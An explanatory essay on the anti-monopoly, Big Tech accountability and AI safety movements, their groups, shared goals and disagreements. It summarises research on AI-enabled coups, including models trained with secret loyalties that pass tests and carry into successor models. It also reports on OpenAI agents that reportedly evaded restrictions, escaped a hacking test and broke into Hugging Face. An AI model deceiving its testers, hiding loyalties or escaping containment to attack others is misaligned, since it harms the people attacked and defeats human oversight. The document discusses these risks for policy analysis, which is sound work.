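# Anti-monopoly and Big Tech accountability movements as allies of AI safety

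## The movements and what each wants

Three movements in the United States and Europe campaign for limits on the companies that build artificial intelligence. Anti-monopoly advocates believe that concentrated corporate power threatens democracy as well as raising prices, and they want governments to break up or regulate dominant companies. The Big Tech accountability movement is a looser collection of privacy, consumer and child-safety groups that fight harms from large technology platforms such as Google and Meta. The AI safety movement is made up of researchers, campaigners and funders whose main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning mass-casualty or irreversible harm from advanced AI, such as bioweapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

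All three movements often name the same companies, but for different reasons, and those reasons explain much about which laws each will support.

### The anti-monopoly movement

Antitrust law restricts monopolies and agreements among competitors. Through the 1960s, American courts and officials mostly applied it on the theory, described in Khan's *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), that a few dominant firms can easily coordinate prices, keep newcomers out, and squeeze customers, suppliers and workers. Judges therefore blocked mergers because of the kind of market they would produce. They worried about conflicts of interest as well as size. For instance, a dominant shoe manufacturer that moved into shoe shops would have a reason to treat competing shops badly.

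In the 1970s and 1980s the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers with ties to the University of Chicago, displaced this view. They held that firms grow large mainly because size is efficient, and that the threat of new rivals keeps even large firms in check. The legal scholar Robert Bork argued that antitrust should have a single goal, "consumer welfare". He meant economic efficiency, but courts and agencies came to measure consumer welfare mostly by what consumers pay. The stated purpose of official merger guidelines changed accordingly, from preserving competitive market structures in 1968 to, by 1982, stopping firms from gaining the power to hold prices above competitive levels.

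Lina Khan, then a law student at Yale, argued that a test based on consumer prices would miss Amazon's market power, because Amazon kept prices low and reported losses for its first seven years. Courts treat selling below cost as irrational, since a firm must somehow recoup the losses, but Khan argued that investors in online platforms reward growth over profit, which makes years of losses a sensible way to take a market. She also argued that once other businesses depend on a platform, its owner can compete against them there, using information it collects from them. Khan proposed either returning to the older antitrust principles or accepting the dominance and imposing the duties of a common carrier, a business such as a railway that must serve all customers on equal terms.

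The price-centred view still has able defenders. Dorsey, Manne and colleagues call it objective, consistent and reliable in *Consumer Welfare & the Rule of Law*, and they have a point, because a judge can measure a price rise more easily than an excess of power. Regulators also look beyond price. Khan acknowledged that, by some measures, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had alleged harm to innovation in about a third of its merger cases over the previous decade, though she thought such concerns rarely drove a case. The price test looks weak for AI because many people use chatbots for free, and a judge can't find a price rise in a free product, whatever happens to the market behind it.

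Khan's circle became known as the New Brandeis School, after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who wanted power and opportunity spread widely through the economy. It was still a small group of scholars, journalists, lawyers and organisers when Khan described it in *The New Brandeis Movement* in 2018. In 2021 its members took office under President Biden. Khan became chair of the FTC, which enforces antitrust and consumer-protection law, in June. Tim Wu, another leading member, joined the White House's National Economic Council, and Jonathan Kanter took over the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in November. Eric Posner's *Biden's Antitrust Revolutionaries*, in Project Syndicate, described the dispute as one between traditional technocrats and a rising movement that thought democracy was at stake. In 2023 Khan's FTC and seventeen states sued Amazon, alleging that it held and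 abused a monopoly in online retail. Khan left the FTC in January 2025.

Outside government, the Open Markets Institute supplies many of the movement's ideas. Khan credits its founder, Barry Lynn, with introducing her to the subject. The institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) proposed that regulators separate cloud computing from the largest platforms and treat it as a public utility, ban those platforms from discriminating among the businesses that rely on them, and reverse mergers and partnerships through which the platforms gain control of AI development. Its examples of monopoly power were Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The institute's current programme, *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, adds Anthropic and OpenAI, which once looked like challengers to Big Tech, to the list of powerful corporations in charge of the technology.

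The American Economic Liberties Project, which launched in February 2020, tries to turn those ideas into policy. It takes no corporate money, and its people move in and out of government. Sarah Miller, its executive director until 2023, also served as Khan's chief of staff at the FTC, and the former FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya now advises it. AI is one of its many concerns, and within two weeks in autumn 2026 its staff issued statements on wine distribution, college sports, prediction markets and secrecy around data centres. When it addresses AI, it tends to see an existing monopoly helping a company build a new one. In August 2026 the American Economic Liberties Project (2026) asked a federal appeals court to ban Google from paying Apple and Samsung for default positions on their devices, and cited the rapid rise of Gemini, Google's AI product, as evidence that the existing remedies were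 too weak.

The Economic Security Project does more public campaigning. Its *Rein in Big Tech* describes a browser extension that let people see how much of the internet's infrastructure the big companies control, and then temporarily cut those companies off. The project also works on public AI, meaning computing power or models that a public body provides as an alternative to private ones.

### The AI stack

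Anti-monopoly writers usually describe the AI industry as a stack, in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into four:

- Chips, the processors that train and run AI systems. Nvidia is the leading designer.
- Cloud computing, the servers and networks that other companies rent. Amazon Web Services is one of the three largest providers.
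- Models, the trained systems themselves, together with the data behind them and the channels through which developers reach them. Anthropic develops the Claude models.
- Applications, the products that people actually use, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

A question typed into ChatGPT uses every layer. Some companies work in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out cloud computing, trains the Gemini models and sells applications that run on them. Khan's worry about Amazon applies here too. A company that controls a lower layer can favour its own products higher up or charge rivals more for access, and several of the lower layers have only a few suppliers.

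Narechania and Sitaraman favor structural separation, which bars a company from owning businesses in two layers of the same industry, and public-utility rules, which require an essential provider to serve all customers on equal terms. They prefer such rules to lawsuits because antitrust cases take years, fix one company's conduct at a time, and come before courts that have narrowed the relevant doctrines over four decades. They also reject the complaint that AI moves too fast to regulate, because they consider the supply chain beneath the fast-changing models and applications fairly stable.

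They also claim that some harms people blame on particular AI products, such as bias and invasions of privacy, may come partly from the lack of alternatives. With more competition, customers could choose products that treat them better.

### Consumer and platform-accountability groups

The accountability groups start from injuries to users. Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen, the oldest of the main groups, in 1971 as part of his activism on the American car industry (Ballotpedia, *Public Citizen*). The organisation claims 500,000 members and supporters and says it takes no government or corporate money, according to a profile published by CSPI, another consumer group (*Public Citizen*). Its members lobby Congress and federal agencies, while a sister foundation handles research and litigation. J.B. Branch leads its work on AI, and the Federation of American Scientists' *J.B. Branch* profile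 lists AI accountability, consumer data, product safety and child protection among the subjects.

Public Citizen has long resisted the idea that consumer protection and antitrust compete for attention. In 2022 it led 26 organisations in a letter to Democratic lawmakers who were weighing both privacy and competition bills. In the letter, reported by Common Dreams, the signers said technology companies had been citing polls in favour of privacy laws as evidence that Americans did not want antitrust reform. They called this a "false choice".

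The Tech Oversight Project specialises in research, rapid response and aggressive media work in Washington and the state capitals. In an older mission statement, it asked lawmakers only for antitrust legislation; its *About Us* page now adds online safety, privacy and AI. A letter on AI competition that it posted (Tech Oversight Project, 2023) recommends exploring structural separation, non-discrimination rules and public options, which closely matches the anti-monopoly programme. The group also works with conservatives who distrust the same companies, and it joined a bipartisan letter backing Gail Slater to run the Antitrust Division (Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

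Accountable Tech began in May 2020 by working on election disinformation, then campaigned against the business model of social media. Its *About Our Impact* lists the campaigns. In 2021 the group organised a coalition against "surveillance advertising", which uses data about people's behaviour to target adverts at them. It petitioned the FTC to ban the practice as an unfair method of competition, using an antitrust argument to address a privacy harm. The same year it gathered more than 180,000 signatures against a version of Instagram for children under 13, which Facebook then paused. It also helped to pass design codes for children's online services in California in 2022 and Maryland in 2024.

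Accountable Tech's main contribution on AI is a framework it wrote in 2023 with the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI and corporate power. The three groups asked governments to enforce existing laws, set bright-line rules, and make companies prove at each stage of an AI system's life that it is not harmful. The last demand is close to what AI safety advocates want for the most powerful models. A year later, Accountable Tech campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of such models before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

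Of these groups, the AI Now Institute has the outlook that fits least well with AI safety. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, treats AI primarily as a way for Big Tech to concentrate power. It treats talk of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, as a story that suits the companies telling it. AI Now's staff want less attention to "hypothetical worlds" and more to what AI already does to workers, tenants, immigrants and others subject to automated decisions. The report also calls the technology unreliable and its profits imaginary. Those passages have aged badly, but AI Now is explicit that its argument about power applies whether or not the systems work. AI Now's *A Roadmap for Action* advises fellow advocates to connect AI to economic populism and to issues that people meet in their own lives.

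In practice, anti-monopoly and accountability groups overlap considerably. On Antitrust Day in April 2022, more than 100 advocacy groups, along with smaller technology firms such as Yelp and DuckDuckGo, lobbied for two bills to stop dominant platforms and app stores from favouring their own products. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Common Dreams that antitrust reform would help hold the companies accountable for disinformation, misuse of personal data and the targeting of children. When Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by 29 states that it had misrepresented the risks of its platforms to children's mental health, the American Economic Liberties Project (2026), an anti-monopoly group, welcomed the deal as a first step and called on Congress to act.

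### The AI safety movement

AI safety advocates worry most about what AI itself may do, or allow someone to do. A model that can help a skilled biologist might also help a terrorist. A system that can run long projects without supervision might pursue aims its developers never intended and resist correction. Much of this worry is about frontier models, those among the most capable of their time.

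Few companies can afford the chips and engineers needed to build the most advanced AI models. These frontier labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and if a dangerous new capability appears, it will probably appear first in one of them. Safety advocates watch these companies for that reason, which has little to do with market share. They want governments to require testing, security and incident reporting, sometimes only for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Many also want development to slow down.

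AI safety advocates fear the rivalry between labs as much as the labs themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety, in which each company cuts precautions to keep up. Amanda Askell and colleagues, quoted in Lawfare, describe the race as a collective action problem: all the labs would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it should press on. A lab that thinks it is more careful than its competitors has another reason to continue. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

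The best-known advocacy group is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies in Washington and the states on behalf of the research-minded Center for AI Safety. In 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode's background is closer to Accountable Tech's. Sneha Revanur started it in 2020, while still at school, as a youth campaign against biased algorithms, and it later took up catastrophic risk alongside harms to children.

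### Where the programmes meet

| Movement | The harm | The culprit | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-monopoly | Private power over markets and democracy | Companies that dominate one or more layers of the stack | Break-ups, structural separation, public-utility rules, public AI |
| Big Tech accountability | Injury to users, children, workers and privacy | Platforms whose profits depend on harmful products | Liability, privacy and design rules, enforcement of existing law |
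| AI safety | Mass-casualty or irreversible harm | Frontier labs racing one another | Testing, security and reporting rules, a coordinated slowdown |

Campaigners from all three movements could sign a complaint about reckless AI companies. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a framework by AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech, refers to a "toxic arms race" among a few Big Tech firms, a phrase a safety advocate might have written. But Narechania and Sitaraman expect more competition to yield better products, while Felstead sees competitive pressure itself as a source of danger.

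The difference became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the leading labs cooperate on slowing down and asked the American government to make such talks possible. To someone worried about a race, this looks roughly like a way out. But *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in a magazine with a long interest in monopoly, called the labs' request for an antitrust exemption, which would legally permit competitors to cooperate, "a ruse". The movements share opponents, but it is an open question whether they agree on enough laws to be useful to one another.

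## The case for an alliance against concentrated power

Anti-monopoly advocates and AI safety researchers both fear that a few people will gain power that nobody else can check. The advocates worry about the owners of dominant companies and the researchers about whoever controls the most capable AI systems, and at a company like Google these are the same people.

### How economic power becomes political power

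American antitrust law began partly as a defence of self-government. Senator John Sherman, after whom the first federal antitrust act is named, told his colleagues in 1890 that people who would not endure a king in politics should not endure one over the production and sale of necessities.

The argument is that economic and political power reinforce each other. A dominant company earns more than it could under competition and spends some of the surplus on lobbyists and election campaigns. Politicians then write rules that protect its position, which brings in more money. A government that relies on the company's cloud servers will also hesitate to punish it. The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* applies this argument to AI, where a few technology giants "hold the reins".

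Companies that compete for customers can still lobby together against a law they all dislike. Barnett (2026) argues that there is little basis for antitrust intervention in AI markets at this stage, because the large platforms compete with one another and with specialised developers. That may be right about prices and products, but it doesn't address the political claim.

It is less clear how much influence technology companies' money buys. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes Sanders on the "hundreds of millions of dollars" they put into campaigns and lobbying, but also reports that American voters helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November 2026 midterms.

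### AI-enabled coups

Safety researchers developed a similar concern without starting from markets. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought, examines how a very small group might use advanced AI to seize power in a country, even an established democracy.

Anyone who wants to take over a state today needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep the power and networks running. Any of them may refuse, stall or warn somebody. That possibility protects a country even when its laws and courts have failed. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove this protection.

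The most direct way AI could concentrate power is for a president or general to replace human staff with AI systems that obey only him. Once these systems do the work of the army and the civil service, he no longer has to persuade anyone, and the people who might have refused an illegal order have lost their jobs.

Secret loyalties would let someone inside an AI company do the same thing covertly. That person could train a model to serve his interests while behaving normally in tests. The company could then sell the model to the armed forces and ministries, which would rely on it until it acted on his behalf. If the company uses its models to build their successors, the loyalty could pass to the new models without anyone adding it again.

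If a lab develops a system that is far better than any human at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, a few executives or officials could use many copies of it for their own plans before the rest of the world has anything comparable. Exclusive access would let them do this even if the system had no hidden loyalty to them.

The argument is a forecast based on how AI could help plotters seize power, and they would succeed only if several conditions held. AI would have to become good enough to run most of a state, governments would have to give it control of their security forces without adequate safeguards, and its secret loyalty to the plotters would have to survive testing designed to find it. Still, the plotters would need far fewer accomplices than they do now, and safeguards would have to be in place before governments deployed the AI.

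The proposed remedies include rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of a lab's strongest capabilities among parties who can watch each other. Another is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. An anti-monopoly advocate would recommend this anyway, because a buyer with one supplier has little bargaining power.

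Even well-meaning companies can trouble people who distrust concentrated power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that an institution that controls access to frontier AI can start to see itself as the technology's governor. He criticizes Anthropic's leaders for assuming that a certain decision was theirs to make, regardless of whether they made it well.

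### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output. Companies therefore need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this everyday dependence may matter more than votes and boycotts.

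The paper, which is about how humanity might permanently lose control of its future, compares what might follow to the politics of oil states. A government that lives on oil revenue can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Taxes on AI profits could put any government in that position. Companies, meanwhile, would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and so grow wealthier. The paper cites the tobacco industry's long campaign as a precedent. The anti-monopoly movement describes the same loop.

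The paper gives anti-monopoly advocates less support on remedies. Competition drives much of the process, because a firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that hands decisions to machines. Splitting one giant into four rivals would not reduce that pressure and might increase it. Redistribution also has a drawback, because if citizens live on AI wealth that the state hands out, the state gains leverage over them while they lose leverage over it.

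*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to question, because people who are losing their jobs still have votes, and the data-centre ballots suggest that some will use them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies and countries that resist tend to lose out to those that don't. This argument seems stronger for a single town or firm than for a large country acting with others. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

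### Market share and control of a capability

The two movements can disagree about whether the same industry has a problem. If five AI labs each held a fifth of the market, American courts would be unlikely to consider any of them a monopolist, because they rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market.

Merger rules are stricter. Officials square each company's percentage market share and add up the results, which gives 5 × 20² = 2,000 here. That counts as moderately concentrated under the 2010 guidelines but highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800. Officials would now probably object if two of the labs tried to merge, but they would have no obvious case against the five as they stand.

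Suppose that one lab builds a model that can break into almost any military network, and keeps it for internal use. The lab's market share stays at 20 per cent because it hasn't sold the model to anyone. By the usual measures, competition is as healthy as before, but the lab alone controls a capability that could help it, or a faction inside it, take power.

Conversely, a company might hold 90 per cent of the chatbot market through default settings and habit, while its rivals have models just as good. That would concern antitrust enforcers, but someone worried about coups would have less reason for alarm, since other people could use equally capable systems to detect and resist an attempt.

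Competition helps prevent coups only if rivals stay close in capability and outsiders can use their systems as a check. Antitrust cases may also be too slow to stop someone from exploiting a lead of a few months. To notice such a lead, a government would need to know what labs run internally, which it can't learn from sales figures. The reporting rules and audits that safety advocates want could supply this information.

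More competitors would create risks that an antitrust test doesn't measure. If five labs can all build a dangerous model, none has exclusive control of it, but thieves have five places to steal it from and each lab has four rivals to race. Antitrust law also applies to companies, while the plotter in *AI-Enabled Coups* may be a head of state. A reform that moves control of AI from executives to the government could make a coup by executives less likely and a coup by a head of state more likely.

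### What the two sides have signed

The Tech Oversight Project (2023) and ten other groups, including the American Economic Liberties Project, Accountable Tech and the Open Markets Institute, wrote to President Biden's chief economic adviser, Lael Brainard, about AI competition in December 2023. They welcomed Biden's recent executive order on AI safety, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. But they thought the order did too little about competition, and asked for more guidance against monopolistic behaviour, public investment in infrastructure, and support for open-source software.

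The letter shows that anti-monopoly groups could praise a safety measure and still consider it unfinished. It is weaker evidence of an alliance, because no AI safety group signed it and it doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Its request for open-source software could even worsen some of those risks, since anyone, including a terrorist, can download an open model.

The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* went much further in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, the safety group behind the 2023 pause letter, convened the effort. i-SCOOP's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes a series of drafting meetings, then a closed gathering in January of about 90 political and community leaders at a New Orleans hotel. The institute's Emilia Javorsky said the organisers had deliberately left out industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Ground News' summary of press coverage, *Future of Life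 Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has five parts, the second of which is "Avoiding Concentration of Power." It calls for avoiding AI monopolies that "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship." It also opposes bailouts and exemptions from oversight for AI companies, and decisions that would irreversibly limit humanity's options. Other parts of the declaration oppose undue corporate influence over regulation and call for prohibiting superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

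More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed. The individual signatories include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Ralph Nader. Public Citizen, the Economic Security Project and the Tech Oversight Project signed alongside safety groups such as Encode and ControlAI.

Only three of the eleven groups behind the 2023 letter appeared on the declaration's list in April 2026, counting Demand Progress, whose education fund signed. The Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project, the two groups most devoted to fighting monopoly, were missing. They may not have been invited or had time, so their absence doesn't prove that they refused. Still, the declaration was more successful at bringing in consumer and accountability groups than antitrust specialists.

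The monopoly plank is also easy to sign because it neither defines a monopoly nor proposes a remedy. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, signed it. The Project Liberty Institute, another signer, noted that the mechanisms for keeping AI competitive "will need elaboration". The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, backed the declaration's spirit and added its own statement warning against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

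Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) suggests that the public supports both anti-monopoly policy and AI safety restrictions. In an online survey of 1,004 likely voters in February, 69 per cent preferred preventing AI monopolies and sharing the benefits broadly, while 16 per cent chose the alternative, that concentration is natural and policy shouldn't punish size. In a separate question, 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, and 9 per cent disagreed.

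An advocacy group wrote these questions to test its own principles, and the monopoly question combines two ideas. A voter who cares about sharing the gains but not about company size had to choose the same answer as a committed trust-buster. The margins are wide enough that the overall result would hold even if loaded wording swayed some respondents, but they are little evidence of which antitrust measures people would accept.

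### Politicians who join the causes

Bernie Sanders has gone furthest in putting the two arguments into legislation. He came to catastrophic risk through economics. In October 2025, a report from his office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). When he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres, they made it conditional on both safety and a fair division of the gains (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In June 2026 he proposed giving the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, partly because the American people "must have the ability to slow it down" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

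By September, loss of control had become the main argument. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) opens with messages that OpenAI's AI agents sent one another that summer, when more than 1,000 of them got around their restrictions and hacked another company. Sanders concludes that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Representative Greg Casar, his partner on a bill to ban superintelligence, complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

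Sanders's two fears are partly in tension, because if the companies can't control their AI systems, their owners can't use those systems to stage a coup or rule. But nobody knows which problem will come first, and in both cases a few executives are taking the risk on everyone else's behalf. A person can reasonably object to that without deciding between the two fears.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. It defines superintelligence partly as AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. That would cover a system people used to stage a coup as well as one that went rogue. The definition also covers any AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which might include models already on sale.

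The cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so its leaders would need oversight too. The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027. Gioino notes that Democrats will then control both chambers and decide which bills get a vote.

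## Why many Big Tech critics distrust the AI safety movement

Sanders is unusual among the industry's critics on the left. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) quotes four leading left-wing magazines that describe AI as little more than a machine for predicting or rearranging words. Someone who believes that will think talk of catastrophe absurd. But many critics distrust the AI safety movement for reasons that would hold even if AI were extremely capable. They think warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from people AI already harms, advertise the companies' products, and leave the companies' owners and business models unchallenged. Some also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit, or dislike the movement's billionaire donors.

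### Attention to present harms

In October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, 2023). Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the British union federation. The signatories included the AFL-CIO and several international union confederations, according to Ekklesia.

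The signatories objected to a closed event about "remote 'existential risks'", in the wording UNI Global Union published, when millions of people felt AI's harms "in the here and now". Kate Bell of the TUC mentioned software that helps decide who gets hired and fired. They objected as much to the guest list as to the agenda, because the companies that built the frontier systems would help shape the rules without the workers subject to them being present.

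Two weeks later, the Open Markets Institute published its AI report, which listed harms including misinformation, the decline of journalism, exploitation of workers and surveillance advertising. Because regulators have limited resources, the institute wanted them to rank their goals, focus on threats to liberty and democratic institutions, and ask for new laws and agencies only where strictly necessary. At the institute's first event on AI, Tim Wu and two other speakers urged policymakers to make the technology safer for the public now and leave aside far-off "Terminator scenarios". Putting present harms first was easier to defend in 2023, when chatbots were, in Kagan-Kans's words, "more toy than tool".

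By 2025 the AI Now Institute was basing campaign advice on this complaint. Its staff believed that most people did not yet see how the AI industry works against them, partly because the best-known warnings were about technical bias or existential risk, which are often remote from people's material lives. They suggested organising around data centres and software that uses personal information to set each customer's price or each worker's pay.

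In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about immediate harms. In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, cites these results to support the safety side's usual reply that people can worry about both.

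That is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about institutions. Someone reading a headline can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a summit has two days and a limited number of seats, and a legislature can pass only so many bills. The 2023 letter was about these institutional limits, which a survey experiment can't measure. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Critics could strengthen their case by identifying measures, such as rules on hiring software, that failed because lawmakers were busy with catastrophic risk.

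A different test suggests that catastrophe is too weak a message to draw many people away from other causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a trial of campaign messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least. This result supports AI Now's advice on campaigning better than it supports the claim of distraction. It also gives safety advocates a self-interested reason to want unions and children's groups as partners.

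In the summer of 2026, present and future harms became harder to tell apart. The OpenAI agents whose messages Sanders quoted had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about an "imminent risk" to their citizens from a company that put profits first. Safety advocates had warned about loss of control for years, and state officials were now treating a case of it as ordinary corporate misconduct.

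### Danger as advertising

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of *Artificial Power*, argues that promises and warnings about artificial general intelligence have much the same effect. A company that says its systems may cure most diseases and a company that says they may end civilisation are both telling investors that the product is enormously powerful. The warnings also encourage governments to see AI as an arms race with China, and so to help American companies move faster. They reduce the policy choices to speeding up or slowing down. And if AI is going to transform everything, the people who build it start to look like experts on everything, and nurses, for example, lose their say over how a hospital uses it.

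The chapter even claims that those most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. It cites an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, about why he had come to fear the technology. The argument is about the effect of what Hinton said, so readers can accept it without thinking he was insincere.

AI Now's staff also thought the warnings were wrong about the technology. They cited a survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. But systems that fall well short of general intelligence can still be dangerous, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

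Some people called that attack a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* dismissed this as ridiculous because the agents had hacked one of OpenAI's partners, the company hadn't noticed for several days, and the police had become involved. The security expert Vinh Nguyen, interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*, called the attack a real incident of a kind experts had anticipated.

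Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a better version of the argument, one that accepts that the attack happened. In her 2026 PBS interview, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?*, she blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented it. In a passage quoted in AI Now Institute's piece of the same title, she argued that headlines about machines going rogue help the company because they excuse its managers and make its models look powerful.

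Khlaaf is right that "the AI did it" is a convenient story for a company that failed to contain its own experiment. But the poor containment mattered because the agents were capable enough to break into another company once they got out. A weaker model in the same faulty environment would have done little damage. A safety advocate could agree with nearly everything Khlaaf said about OpenAI's conduct and conclude that outsiders should inspect such tests before they begin.

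Companies can also profit from a danger that is real. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many others published an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks, for which organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reported that the signatories wanted governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to "capable defensive AI". Several signatories sell AI, so they were asking governments to spend public money on products like their own.

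J.B. Branch replied the same day in Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, accusing the companies of releasing powerful systems, paying lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards, and then crying for help. But instead of dismissing the threat as hype, he argued that if it was serious enough to demand urgent government action, it was serious enough for binding rules, independent oversight and accountability for the companies. Most AI safety advocates would agree. Branch's reply shows that a critic can suspect a company's motives for issuing a warning and still use the warning to argue for regulating the company.

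### Ownership and business models

AI safety researchers spend much of their time testing how models behave. In the summary of *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute calls it "blinkered" to ask whether one AI system is good or bad. It would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, linked to Microsoft's monopoly and the technology industry's business model, is good for society. In 2023, the Open Markets Institute had similarly claimed that nobody could fully understand or address AI's harms without considering monopoly power.

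Even if a chatbot passes every test for dangerous behaviour, its owner could still use what people confide in it to sell them things, or use its position to put financial pressure on the newspapers whose work the chatbot summarises. The Open Markets Institute now studies the first problem, among other subjects. The critics are right that a test for bioweapons knowledge won't detect either one.

But changing who owns a dangerous model won't make it safe. Even if regulators had separated every cloud business from every AI lab before July 2026, OpenAI could still have tested hacking agents in a badly secured environment, and so could a public laboratory. Ownership affects the pressure to cut corners on safety, and perhaps who pays for the damage, but somebody still has to check whether the containment works.

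The critics are less fair when they suggest that the safety movement ignores commercial incentives, because fear of a race between labs is central to the movement's case for regulation. A better criticism is that safety advocates call the profit motive a cause of danger but mostly propose testing and reporting rules, which leave that motive in place.

### Between the two sides

Some researchers accept parts of both positions. In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and criticised both utopians and doomsayers for treating it as something like a separate species. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani started a research organisation, STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out its outlook. The three expect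 AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends more on how fast people and organisations can change than on the technology itself.

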